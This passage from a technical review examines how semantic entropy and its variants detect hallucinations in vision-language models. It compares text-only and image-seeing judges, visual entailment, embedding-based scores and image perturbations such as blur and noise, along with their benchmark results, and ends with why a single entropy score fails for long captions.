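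Clustering more answers together gives more opportunities for a chain. Gautam and colleagues merge by chains, and cluster the answers to the original image together with those to altered copies of it. They add a filter on contradictions to stop opposites from merging, but the filter depends on the judge recognising the contradiction. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) pools ten answers from each of six VLMs and clusters all 60 together. Its judge is Qwen3-4B, a language model whose prompt contains neither the image nor the question. Every connected group of answers becomes a cluster, so two answers from one VLM can end up together because an answer from a different VLM links them.

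This matters for *VISTA* because it is meant to find VLMs whose responses to a subject are unusually uniform and differ from those of other VLMs. Low entropy is one of its criteria for flagging a case, and 96% of the 142 flagged cases had an entropy of zero. Four people reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed 137 by majority vote, so false mergers don't seem to have caused many false alarms. But the review didn't measure how accurate the clusters were in cases that weren't flagged.

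### When the picture decides

A text-only judge treats "mug" and "cup" as different answers because a mug is a kind of cup but not every cup is a mug. If the photograph shows only one drinking vessel, both words name the same object and separating them is wrong. A judge that also receives the image could merge them. But if the photograph shows a mug and a separate paper cup, the two answers may refer to different objects, and merging them would hide a real disagreement.

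Descriptions that identify a person or object by different features are harder to compare. Suppose the question is "Who is holding the umbrella?" and the VLM answers "the man on the left" five times and "the man in the red shirt" five times. Neither phrase entails the other, so a text-only judge makes two clusters and the entropy is 0.693, whatever the picture shows. That is correct if the phrases describe different men, but if the man on the left is the one in the red shirt, all ten answers refer to the same person and the entropy should be zero.

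The image can also show that two similar phrases differ in meaning. Asked which of a dog's ears has a tag, a VLM might answer "the dog's left ear" or "the ear on the left". A text-only judge could easily treat these as the same answer, which is correct if the photograph shows the dog from behind. If the dog faces the camera, its left ear is on the right of the picture, so the two answers name different ears. A judge that merges them then reports no uncertainty.

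Splitting answers that refer to the same object creates false alarms, while merging answers that refer to different objects makes errors harder to detect. How often either happens depends on the questions. Counts, colours and yes-or-no answers can usually be compared without the picture, but comparing answers about which person, location or part is meant often requires it.

### Matching is different from verification

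A judge that sees the image can decide whether two answers mean the same given the image, or whether the image supports a single answer. The second is a different task, verification, which researchers usually study as visual entailment.

Visual entailment is the task of labeling a statement as entailment, contradiction or neutral, given an image. For a photograph of a man walking a dog in a park, "A person is outdoors" is entailment because the image supports it. "The man is asleep" is contradiction, and "The man is walking home" is neutral because the photograph doesn't show where he is going. *MAVIS* (2025) applies the same idea to long answers that cite sources, checking each statement against the text or image it cites.

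Current VLMs make many errors at this task. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) tested two VLMs, each with about 8 billion parameters, on a standard set of 17,901 image–statement pairs without training them on the task. The best single method was right on 76.5% of the pairs. Using a small trained classifier to combine twelve predictions from the two VLMs raised accuracy to 80.3%, so a verifier of this kind would mislabel roughly one statement in four or five. At least one of the twelve predictions was right in 94.1% of cases, but picking it out was difficult.

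Even a perfect verifier would be unsuitable for clustering. Suppose a table holds a mug and a newspaper, and five samples answer "mug" while five answer "newspaper". The image supports both answers, so grouping them by the verifier's label would give an entropy of zero although the samples differ. Wrong answers can also be grouped together. If the VLM is shown a husky and answers "wolf" five times and "coyote" five times, the image contradicts all ten answers. They get the same label, so the entropy is again zero, even though the disagreement should have been flagged.

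Adding an image to bidirectional entailment can easily turn it into a test of whether the image supports each answer. A natural prompt would give the judge the image and the first answer, and ask whether the second answer follows. Suppose the answers are "a mug" and "a newspaper", and the image shows both on a table. Each answer follows from the image alone, whatever the other answer is, so the test would merge them, as it would any two answers that the image supports. It is better to ask the judge whether the two answers refer to the same thing, or state the same fact, in this picture, and to tell it to ignore whether they are correct. "Wolf" and "grey wolf" could then match in the husky photograph even though both are wrong.

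Verification may still find errors, including ones that appear in every sample. However, it relies on how a second model interprets the picture and does not measure how far the first model's answers agree. A program that combines verification with agreement should report a separate score for each. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell from a rise in AUROC whether the clusters had improved.

### The case against an image-seeing judge

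A judge that sees the image can misread it in the same way as the VLM that answered. Suppose a VLM mistakes the colour of a shirt and so picks the wrong man, calling him "the man on the left" in some samples and "the man in the red shirt" in others. A judge with a similar visual encoder may make the same mistake and merge the two answers, which lowers the entropy for a wrong answer. A text-only judge would have kept them apart, and the higher entropy would have signalled a possible error. The risk of a shared mistake is greatest when the answering VLM is also the judge.

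Including the image also makes each comparison take more compute. Med-Gemma, one of the VLMs in the medical comparison, turns every image into 256 visual tokens, far more than most pairs of short answers contain. With up to 90 calls per question, the image can add about 23,000 tokens unless the program stores the processed image and reuses it.

The judge may also barely use the image it is given. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) gave a VLM a black picture in place of each photograph. Accuracy fell to chance, but this was a fairly small drop from its accuracy with the real photographs. The model also labelled most statements as entailment and invented evidence for them, in one case describing two people in basketball jerseys. A judge with this bias would merge too many answers while appearing to base its verdicts on the picture.

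Irrelevant images can also change a judge's verdict. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, tested this in a September 2026 experiment on thirteen VLM judges. They used 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that can be read literally or figuratively, such as "kicked the bucket". The judges chose one of four labels for how literal the phrase was. They were told to decide from the sentence alone, so the accompanying image did not affect the correct label.

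Each judge labelled every sentence with no image, with an image that fitted the sentence's meaning, and with a misleading image that showed the other reading. Omar and colleagues repeated this with four kinds of prompt, and with and without an instruction to ignore the image, collecting 52,000 labels. They always took the most likely output, so random sampling did not cause the changes. In the runs with the instruction to ignore the image, they found:

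| Change to the input | Labels that changed, all 13 judges | Labels that changed, 7 better judges |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fitting image | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Adding a misleading image | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Deleting the instruction to ignore the image | 11.6% | 8.8% |

The seven better judges are those that, in at least one set-up, agreed with human annotators well enough to pass a test for replacing them. They changed their labels less often than the other judges, but still changed about one in seven.

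The changes did not follow what the image showed. When a judge gave different labels with the two images, only 37% of the differences went towards the meaning shown in the image. Agreement with the human majority stayed almost the same, at 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a fitting one and 54.7% with a misleading one. Average agreement alone would not have revealed the instability, because the changes cancelled out.

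This is indirect evidence about clustering, because labelling idioms is a different task from matching answers. It is also a hard task, on which the human annotators agreed only moderately. With four labels, a judge can also change its label without switching between literal and figurative. Among the seven better judges, 71% of the differences between the two images were of this kind. A yes-or-no verdict on whether two answers match might be more stable.

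If matching verdicts did change that often, it would considerably affect individual questions. The mug example has three distinct answers, so there are three pairs to compare. If each verdict independently had a 15.9% chance of changing, at least one would change 41% of the time. Averaging over many questions wouldn't help a user decide whether to trust one particular answer. These changes are a problem mainly for pairs where the image is irrelevant, such as "two" and "2". The image should change the verdict for pairs like "the man on the left" and "the man in the red shirt".

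One compromise is to run a text-only judge first and use the image only for pairs that the text doesn't settle, which are those where only one answer entails the other, or where neither entails nor contradicts the other. In the mug example, only "mug" and "cup" would need the image. This limits the computation and keeps most of the text-only verdicts, but it would miss the text-only judge's confident error about the dog's left ear.

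A search of the preprint literature found no experiment that clusters the same VLM answers with both a text-only judge and an image-seeing one, though one may exist elsewhere. The case for image-seeing judges therefore rests on examples like those above. A fair test would use the same VLM as the judge with the correct image, no image and an unrelated image. The unrelated image would show whether any improvement came from what the correct image contains. Human labels for whether the answers match would also help, because a judge can raise AUROC by checking whether answers are correct instead of whether they mean the same.

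### The answering model's own embeddings

It is also possible to bring the image into the comparison without any judge. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, use the numbers that the answering VLM computes internally at the end of each sampled answer. The VLM has processed the image and the question by then, so these embeddings can depend on both. Lau and colleagues don't form clusters. They measure how widely the embeddings of the *k* sampled answers spread out, and add a term for how improbable the answers were:

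$$V = \frac{1}{2k}\log\det\left(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I\right) + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

Each row of the matrix $\Phi$ is the embedding of one answer, scaled to length 1. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span, so it is large when they point in different directions and small when they nearly coincide. If we ignore the small constant $\epsilon$, the first term for two answers with cosine similarity *s* is ¼ ln(1 − *s*²). This is 0 for unrelated answers (*s* = 0), −0.42 at a similarity of 0.9 and −0.98 at 0.99.

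In the second term, $p_i$ is the VLM's probability for the whole answer *i*, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. The term's average estimates the chance that two random answers differ in wording. If the VLM's true probabilities are 0.6 for "mug", 0.3 for "cup" and 0.1 for "bowl", that chance is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. The result would be the same if "giraffe" replaced "cup" at the same probability, so the information about meaning has to come from the first term.

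Lau and colleagues report that the combined score detects errors better than existing methods on questions about images, audio and video. The method needs no second model and no calls to compare pairs of answers, but it needs access to the VLM's internal values. For a commercial VLM that returns only text, they use another model's internal values instead. Like semantic entropy, the method does not address errors that the VLM repeats in every sample.

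Short answers are a problem for the first term. Identical answers to the same image and question have identical embeddings, so the determinant would be zero without $\epsilon$. With ten samples and only three distinct answers, the value therefore depends strongly on $\epsilon$ and on the number of distinct strings, where "mug" and "a mug" count as two.

The embeddings also come from the model whose errors the score is meant to find. If the VLM wrongly represents two men as one, its embeddings may place the answers about them close together. Hoche and colleagues found a separate weakness in the internal states of language models, which gave an average similarity of 0.87 to contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". They didn't test embeddings taken from a VLM the way Lau and colleagues do, but answers about pictures often share an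 ending too, as in "the man is holding the umbrella" and "the woman is holding the umbrella".

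## Changing the image between samples

Plain sampling can only produce answers to which the VLM gives some probability for the exact image it receives. In the bag example from Ta and colleagues, every sample was "pouch", so the entropy was low even though the answer was wrong. An image perturbation is a small change to the image, such as added noise, meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. It slightly alters the numbers that the visual encoder passes to the language model. If the encoded image fit "pouch" only slightly better than "bag", some altered copies may fit "bag" better. In this example, the altered copies produced "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", and the entropy rose.

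Changing the image between samples helps detect errors only if the model's wrong readings change more easily than its correct ones. Some errors persist under any reasonable amount of noise, and a slight blur may change a correct reading of a small or distant object.

Ta and colleagues tested for the effect on VILP, a benchmark of 900 items in which the wording of the question suggests an answer that the picture may contradict. From the adversarial items that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong, they selected the 20% with the most definite visual representations, where plain semantic entropy had been low, and added noise to the images. The noise raised the entropy by 0.16 on average. With ten samples, a single differing answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.325, so the average rise is equivalent to about one differing answer for every two images. On a second VLM and a second benchmark, the rises were between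 0.08 and 0.09, and one of the four results was not statistically significant. Noise therefore exposes some hidden alternative answers but probably leaves many confident errors undetected.

The analysis covers only wrong answers. Noise might raise the entropy of correct answers just as much, and then the increase would not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A test of this needs both correct and wrong answers, as in the experiments below.

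### Blurring the image and rewording the question

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, changed the image and the question together. Their method has six steps:

1. Run the VLM on the original image and question at temperature 0.1 and keep the answer.
2. Make five copies of the image with increasing Gaussian blur, using radii of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4.
3. Ask a small language model to reword the question five times, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5, so that the wording tends to drift further each time.
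4. Pair the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest, and sample one answer for each pair at a higher temperature.
5. Cluster the five answers by bidirectional entailment and compute the entropy of the clusters.
6. Flag the original answer as a likely hallucination if the entropy is above 1.

The score is ordinary discrete semantic entropy, and only the source of the answers is new. Zhang and colleagues explain the blur with the example of a near-sighted person, who is probably sure what an object is if they recognise it equally well with and without glasses.

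They tested ten VLMs on two free-form benchmarks, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench, and two multiple-choice ones, MMMU and ScienceQA. They measured accuracy, the share of answers that the method correctly flagged or correctly left alone. The method was more accurate than plain semantic entropy in 39 of 40 comparisons. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%.

Two details weaken this result. On MMMU, the published baseline figures for the last five VLMs match those for the first five to two decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. The fixed entropy threshold of 1 is a bigger problem. Five samples must form at least three clusters to exceed it, and even a 3–1–1 split has an entropy of only 0.95. Plain sampling often produces less variety than that. A method that adds variety to the samples for every question will flag more answers, which raises detection accuracy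 wherever the VLM is usually wrong, even if the method is no better at ranking right and wrong answers. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also tested blur and rewording separately, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet. Accuracy was 72.5% with neither, 74.3% with rewording alone, 77.1% with blur alone and 82.1% with both. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so the net gain was ten correct decisions from blur alone and four from rewording alone.

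The 82.1% also depended on the settings. Radii from 0.1 to 0.5 gave 75.7%, and radii from 0.5 to 2.5 gave 76.2%. Rewording the questions with a 7-billion-parameter language model instead of the 3-billion-parameter one gave 73.4%. Eleven other kinds of image change, including noise, cropping and rotation, gave between 64.7% and 74.3%. These comparisons used the same 218 questions as the main result, so part of the advantage of the chosen settings may be luck.

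### Contrasting a clean and a noisy image

Medical images make the choice of perturbation harder, because the evidence for a diagnosis may be a faint line or a slight change in brightness. A strong change can erase it, while a VLM that relies mostly on the question may ignore a weak one. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, tried to get around this by comparing two sets of answers:

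1. Make ten slightly altered copies of the image by random cropping, rotation, shifting and changes of brightness and contrast. Sample one answer for each at temperature 1.
2. Cluster these answers and compute the probability *P* of each cluster.
3. Add noise to the original image, sample answers to the same question, and compute a second set of cluster probabilities *P′*.
4. Use the entailment judge to match the clusters in the two sets, so that both distributions cover the same meanings.
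5. Combine the two distributions and take the entropy of the result.

The combination in step 5 is

$$P_{con} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)P - \alpha P'\big)$$

with $\alpha = 1$. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, by exponentiating each and dividing by the total.

Zhang and colleagues treat an answer that changes with the image as a sign of uncertainty. Liao and colleagues instead treat a large drop in an answer's probability under noise as a sign that the answer depended on the image, so they give that answer more weight. They do not boost an answer that is equally common with and without noise, because it may come from the question alone.

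Suppose the slightly altered copies give "mug" a share of 0.6, "cup" 0.3 and "bowl" 0.1. If the noisy image gives the same shares, the subtraction leaves them unchanged, softmax turns them into 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and the entropy is 1.08. If the noisy image gives "mug" 0.2, "cup" 0.3 and "bowl" 0.5, the combined values are 1.0, 0.3 and −0.3, which softmax turns into 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, and the entropy falls to 0.97. Both results are close to the maximum for three clusters, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because softmax gives similar probabilities to values this close together. If every answer from both sets falls into one cluster, the score is zero, as it is for plain semantic entropy.

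Liao and colleagues tested two medical VLMs on questions about chest X-rays (MIMIC-Diff-VQA) and about radiology images more generally (VQA-RAD). On the open-ended questions, the AUROC values were:

| VLM | Dataset | Plain semantic entropy | Vision-amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| CheXagent | VQA-RAD | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LLaVA-Med | MIMIC-Diff-VQA | 0.748 | 0.759 |
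| LLaVA-Med | VQA-RAD | 0.636 | 0.667 |

The gains are consistent but small. The larger ones come from only 200 questions, while those on MIMIC-Diff-VQA come from more than 12,000. Because the method samples from two versions of the image, it needs 21 runs of the VLM instead of 11 when it draws ten answers from each. For the Qwen models that Seifi and colleagues tested, doubling the number of plain samples alone raised AUROC by about 0.01, roughly the size of the gain on MIMIC-Diff-VQA.

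Altering the image before sampling helped only when combined with the contrast. For CheXagent on MIMIC-Diff-VQA, weak changes alone lowered the AUROC from 0.865 to 0.863, and strong changes lowered it to 0.857. The contrast alone raised it to 0.874, and the full method, which adds weak changes to the contrast, raised it to 0.878. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern with UniVRSE, their extension of the method to whole medical reports. On VQA-RAD with a third VLM, image changes alone left the AUROC at 0.719, the contrast raised it to 0.744, and combining them raised it to 0.763.

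The paper appeared at MICCAI, a medical imaging conference that publishes its reviews. Liao and colleagues told the reviewers that blur with a radius of up to 1.4, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, could hide the details needed to recognise a collapsed lung. One reviewer objected that they had not tested this on a model or with human readers. A senior reviewer made the more basic objection that a good visual encoder should ignore slight noise, so a VLM that reads the picture correctly may give the same answers with and without it. The contrast would then not boost those answers, just as it would not boost answers based on the question alone.

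### Adding noise to the image alone

Ta and colleagues kept the question fixed because they suspected that rewording it would drown out the effect of the image. To test this, they paired several rewordings of each VILP question with several noisy copies of its image, collected an answer for every pair and clustered the answers. They then measured how strongly each cluster *c* was tied to one wording or to one copy of the image:

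$$P_T(c) = \frac{\max_l n_c(l)}{n_c}, \qquad P_I(c) = \frac{\max_m n_c(m)}{n_c}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers in the cluster, $n_c(l)$ the number that came from wording *l*, and $n_c(m)$ the number from image copy *m*. The first value is the text purity and the second is the image purity. Both are averaged over clusters, with larger clusters given more weight.

Pairing four wordings with four image copies gives 16 answers. If each wording produces its own answer regardless of the image noise, text purity is 100% and image purity is 25%. If each image copy produces its own answer regardless of the wording, the two values are swapped. If all 16 answers agree, both are 25%.

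Text purity was higher than image purity for all four VLMs that Ta and colleagues tested. The figures were 54.3% against 38.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, 54.1% against 43.4% for LLaVA-NeXT, 47.8% against 40.2% for InternVL3.5, and 37.4% against 34.6% for Gemma3. The clusters therefore followed the wording more than the image, although only slightly for Gemma3.

The gap in purity is partly due to the different strengths of the two changes. Ta and colleagues found that rewording moved a joint embedding of the image and question four to five times as far as noise did, so stronger noise might have narrowed the gap. The test still supports their practical point that disagreement under combined changes can reflect sensitivity to wording more than uncertainty about the image.

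Their own method, visual semantic entropy, changes only the image:

1. Run the VLM on the original image and question at temperature 0 and keep the answer.
2. Make ten noisy copies of the image by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each pixel.
3. Sample one answer for each copy at temperature 1, with the question unchanged.
4. Cluster the answers, using DeBERTa to measure the distance in meaning between each pair.
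5. In each cluster, choose as representative the answer with the smallest total distance to the others.
6. Compute the average distance between representatives, weighted by cluster size.

The score is

$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, $p_k$ is its representative and *d* is the distance. It is the distance one would expect between the representatives of two randomly drawn answers.

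Suppose the ten noisy copies again produce six answers of "mug", three of "cup" and one of "bowl". Let the distance be 0.2 between "mug" and "cup" and 0.5 for the other two pairs. These distances are invented for illustration. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so

$$U = 2\,(0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.5) = 0.162$$

If "mug" and "cup" were also 0.5 apart, the score would be 0.27. The score counts close meanings as a smaller disagreement, which semantic entropy doesn't do. Different wordings within a cluster don't add to the score, because it uses only the clusters' representatives.

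The score depends on an accurate distance function. If a VLM answers "left" five times and "right" five times, and the function puts those words 0.1 apart, the score is 0.05. That is lower than the score in the mug example, even though the VLM is split evenly between opposite answers. On AOKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need common sense or outside knowledge, replacing DeBERTa with the cosine distance between sentence embeddings lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.783 to 0.685.

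Ta and colleagues compared their method with plain semantic entropy on several benchmarks. VLMs-are-biased is a set of 458 misleading images that tempt a VLM to answer from memory instead of looking. The AUROC values on AOKVQA and on the two benchmarks of misleading items were:

| Benchmark | VLM | Plain semantic entropy | Visual semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.783 |
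| AOKVQA | Gemma3 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| AOKVQA | LLaVA-NeXT | 0.622 | 0.724 |
| AOKVQA | Qwen3-VL | 0.746 | 0.798 |
| AOKVQA | InternVL3.5 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP | Gemma3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs-are-biased | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs-are-biased | Gemma3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

On VILP, plain semantic entropy is barely better than chance for Qwen2.5-VL, at 0.535. Noise raises it to 0.650, but in about one in three pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one still gets the higher uncertainty score. For Gemma3, the method makes almost no difference. Ta and colleagues designed it for images like these, so the results limit how much improvement one can expect from noise.

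On AOKVQA, most of the gain comes from the noise rather than the new formula. Adding noise to plain semantic entropy raised its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 on the three VLMs for which the two changes were tested separately. Switching to the distance-based formula added another 0.003 to 0.022. Noise reportedly also improved semantic nearest neighbour entropy for every VLM, but this is doubtful because the score without noise for Qwen2.5-VL is 0.700 in the ablation and 0.744 in the main comparison. If 0.744 is correct, noise lowered the score to 0.720.

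It's also unclear whether the gain comes from uncertainty about the relevant objects. Ta and colleagues used a segmentation model to find the objects mentioned in each question and answer, and added noise only inside or only outside those regions. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside, 0.783 with noise everywhere and 0.752 with noise outside. They take this as evidence that the score reflects the relevant objects. But the test may have used Qwen2.5-VL, whose AUROC with noise everywhere is also 0.783, and the same formula reached 0.711 on that model without any noise. If so, noise outside the objects was enough to produce more than half of the gain. Some of that may come from useful context around the objects, and some from a general instability that is greater on hard questions.

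### A larger comparison finds no consistent gain

In September 2026, Seifi and colleagues included two of these methods in their comparison of twelve VLMs. Plain semantic entropy and the method of Zhang and colleagues, each with ten samples, had an average AUROC of 0.71 across all benchmarks, as did vision-amplified semantic entropy with five samples. On a smaller set of questions, adding blur to plain semantic entropy left the AUROC at 0.67. Combining blur with rewording also gave 0.67, but lowered the share of questions that the VLMs could answer at a 20% error rate from 0.19 to 0.14. They conclude that perturbations don't consistently improve on plain sampling.

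Vision-amplified semantic entropy looks best when compared with plain semantic entropy at five samples, which scored 0.68. Seifi and colleagues count six VLM runs for the vision-amplified method. However, five answers from each of two images plus the delivered answer would make eleven runs, the same as plain sampling with ten answers plus the delivered one, and by that count the method has no advantage.

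The two research groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ta and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' method of blurring the image and rewording the question together. On AOKVQA, it averaged 0.715 over five VLMs, the same as plain semantic entropy. On MM-Vet, it did worse than plain semantic entropy for both VLMs they tested. This is fairly strong evidence against changing the image and question together. It is still unclear whether changing only the image helps, and the groups' different answers have several possible explanations.

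Seifi and colleagues blurred the images with radii of 0.6 to 1.4, presumably in pixels, but did not test visual semantic entropy. Ta and colleagues found that blur helped both VLMs on AOKVQA, but they used a radius of 1% of the image size, or about six pixels for an image 640 pixels wide. The weaker blur may have changed the images too little to affect current VLMs.

The 90% cut-off that Seifi and colleagues applied to tokens could also have hidden an effect. If noise raised the probability of "bag" from 1% to 8%, with "pouch" at 92%, the cut-off would still exclude "bag" from every sample. Without the cut-off, "bag" would appear in more than half of all sets of ten samples.

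The benchmarks differ as well. Seifi and colleagues included two multiple-choice benchmarks, where answers rarely form more than two clusters, and others that depend heavily on reasoning. Noise in the image should matter less when the VLM's errors come from reasoning rather than perception. Ta and colleagues remark that plain sampling does well on MM-Vet because the benchmark tests reasoning more than visual ambiguity, though their method still beat plain sampling by about 0.06. On OK-VQA, which tests outside knowledge, their gain over plain semantic entropy was only about 0.01 for three of four VLMs. They compared the kinds and strengths of noise on AOKVQA, where they had some of their largest gains, so their settings may suit that benchmark better than others. MM-Vet is the only benchmark that both groups used, and they tested different VLMs on it.

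The studies also used different judges to compare answers. Seifi and colleagues clustered answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, and did not test an alternative. Ta and colleagues used DeBERTa, and their results with cosine distance suggest that the method of comparison matters at least as much as the noise. A judge that separates answers too readily could hide the benefit of noise, because samples drawn without noise would already look varied.

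Nobody has separated these explanations, so the disagreement is unresolved. A direct test would run the same VLMs on the same questions with and without noise, keep the judge, the cut-off and the number of runs fixed, and include both AOKVQA and the benchmarks of Seifi and colleagues. Until such a test is run, plain sampling is the safer default. Adding noise to the image alone is worth trying when the questions depend on what is visible, since it needs no extra runs of the VLM.

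### How much to change the image

The change needs to be strong enough to affect the VLM's answers without altering the correct answer. If it is too weak, the score is the same as with plain sampling but takes extra work to compute. If blur makes an 8 on a road sign look like a 3, however, the new answer is a reasonable reading of the new image and isn't evidence that the model was uncertain about the original.

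Published settings don't give a single safe noise level. Ta and colleagues tried standard deviations from 20 to 500 and got the best AUROC at 20, the lowest they tried, so a lower level might be better still. The AUROC fell only slightly at higher levels, which is surprising because a standard deviation of 500 pushes about four in five mid-grey pixels past black or white, if pixel values run from 0 to 255 as usual. A score that still works on such images may be measuring how hard the question is in general rather than how ambiguous the picture is.

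Liao and colleagues create a deliberately distorted image for their contrast by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a second kind of noise that varies with brightness. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 18 on the 0–255 scale, almost the same as in visual semantic entropy, but Ta and colleagues regard their noise as a small variation that preserves the content. In UniVRSE, Liao and colleagues tried four levels between 0.03 and 0.09, and AUROC was highest at the third.

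The type of change has to suit the question. Flipping a picture swaps left and right, cropping can remove an object that the VLM has to count, and a shift in colour can change the answer to "What colour is the car?" Blur and noise keep objects in place but can destroy small text. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, cropping and erasing parts of the image both did worse than plain semantic entropy. Ta and colleagues, by contrast, got an AUROC of 0.793 for Qwen2.5-VL by hiding random patches, slightly higher than with added noise, although they report the best of several patch settings.

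Many programs shrink large photographs before the VLM processes them, which can weaken noise added beforehand. If each pixel of the smaller image is the average of a 4-by-4 block, the standard deviation of independent noise falls from 20 to 5. Adding noise after resizing is better because the same setting then has a similar effect on every image.

In practice, one can choose the strength on a set of questions with known answers:

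1. Try several strengths, including zero, with the same number of VLM runs for each.
2. At each strength, run the VLM at a low temperature on the altered images. If its accuracy falls clearly below that on the original images, the change is probably too strong.
3. Look at a few dozen altered images to check that a person would still give the reference answer.
4. Compare how much the entropy rises for right and for wrong answers. If neither rises, the change is too weak. If both rise equally, it adds scatter without helping to find errors.
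5. Among the strengths that remain, pick the one with the highest AUROC, and confirm the gain over zero noise on questions that played no part in the choice.

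## Why one score for a whole caption fails

A program can apply the short-answer procedure to captions unchanged, sampling ten descriptions of the image instead of ten answers. For a caption of a few words, this works much as it does for an answer. For a detailed caption, nearly every sample can end up in its own cluster, so the entropy is high whether or not the caption contains an error.

### The chance that two captions match

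Two captions entail each other only if they agree on every detail. Suppose they agree on each detail with probability 0.9, independently of the other details. The chance that they match on all of them is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28 \quad\text{for 12 details}, \qquad 0.9^{30} \approx 0.04 \quad\text{for 30 details}$$

If each caption has 12 details, about 13 of the 45 pairs among ten captions match on average. The captions might form one cluster of five, one of three and two single captions, which gives an entropy of 1.17. With 30 details, only about two pairs match. The captions might then form two clusters of two and six single captions, which gives an entropy of 2.03, close to the maximum of ln 10 = 2.30. With 50 details, at least 75% of ten-caption sets contain no matching pair, and the entropy of those sets is exactly ln 10.

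Actual captions seem to fall within this range. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the captions of Qwen3-VL-4B on IIW-400, a benchmark of images with very detailed human descriptions. The captions averaged 257 tokens and 5.5 facts per 100 tokens, or about 14 facts each. With 14 facts, the chance that two captions match is 0.04 if they agree on each fact with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9.

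These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume independence. A VLM conditions each word on the words before it, so captions that begin alike tend to continue alike. But the number of clusters seems to grow with length even in short text. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and number of clusters when Llama-3.1-8B answered reading-comprehension questions. The model's answers averaged about four words across the study's question sets. Length may not be the only cause, since harder questions may produce both longer answers and more disagreement. On summaries and translations, where each output was one longer sentence, discrete semantic entropy often gave the same value for every input, and a simple measure of word overlap did better.

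Token probabilities don't solve the problem. When every caption is its own cluster, the formula becomes an entropy over strings, which is what semantic entropy was meant to replace. Length-normalised probabilities also vary little between captions, so they barely change the result. If five captions have a value of 0.6 and five have 0.7, the entropy is 2.300, compared with 2.303 if all ten were equal.

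### Omission and contradiction

Captions also differ in what they mention. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a grey sofa, with a cushion beside it and a window behind, and a VLM produces three captions:

- A: "A brown dog lies on a grey sofa beside a cushion."
- B: "A brown dog lies on a grey sofa in front of a window."
- C: "A brown dog lies on a red sofa."

A and B are both true, but neither entails the other, because A leaves out the window and B leaves out the cushion. C is false and contradicts both. Bidirectional entailment puts each caption in its own cluster, so the entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the dog wore a collar and C were instead "A brown dog with a collar lies on a grey sofa", all three captions would be true and the entropy would still be 1.10.

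A judge with the usual three labels should label A and B as neutral, and A and C as a contradiction. The clustering loses this distinction because it treats both pairs only as different in meaning.

Omissions alone can push the score close to its maximum, even if every caption is true. Suppose a VLM mentions a background object in 60% of its captions. Two captions both mention it or both omit it with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. With five such objects, the chance that two captions make the same selection is 0.04, about the same as for 30 details that each match with probability 0.9. A cluttered kitchen will therefore tend to get a higher score than a plain wall because there is more to mention. The prompt "Describe this image" leaves the model to choose which facts to give, whereas the question in visual question answering largely settles that choice.

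### Looser judges

One way to merge compatible captions is to match them if either entails the other. This rule joins "A dog lies on a sofa" with caption A, which only adds detail, but it doesn't join A and B, since each mentions something the other lacks. If five background objects each appear in 60% of captions, one caption in a pair mentions every background object in the other 47% of the time. With ten such objects, the figure is 13%.

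Invented details can also go undetected if one-way entailment counts as a match. "A brown dog lies on a grey sofa beside a cat" entails "A brown dog lies on a grey sofa", so the judge matches them, and the imaginary cat has no effect on the score. Short captions cause another problem. A, B and C all entail "A dog lies on a sofa", so a program that puts all connected captions in one cluster would merge all four, and the entropy would be zero despite the false claim about the sofa's colour.

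A judge could instead separate captions only when they contradict each other. This correctly merges A and B and keeps C apart. However, it catches an error only if another caption contradicts it. Captions rarely mention that an object is absent, so an invented cat usually goes undetected, even if only one caption in ten includes it.

The loosest option is to ask a language model whether two captions make the same core claim. This test would probably merge A, B and C because all three describe a brown dog lying on a sofa. It could still detect a VLM whose captions alternate between a dog and a fox, but it misses errors in the details. Graded similarity scores avoid the choice between match and mismatch, but a low score may come from an omission as easily as from a contradiction.

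### Where errors fall in a long caption

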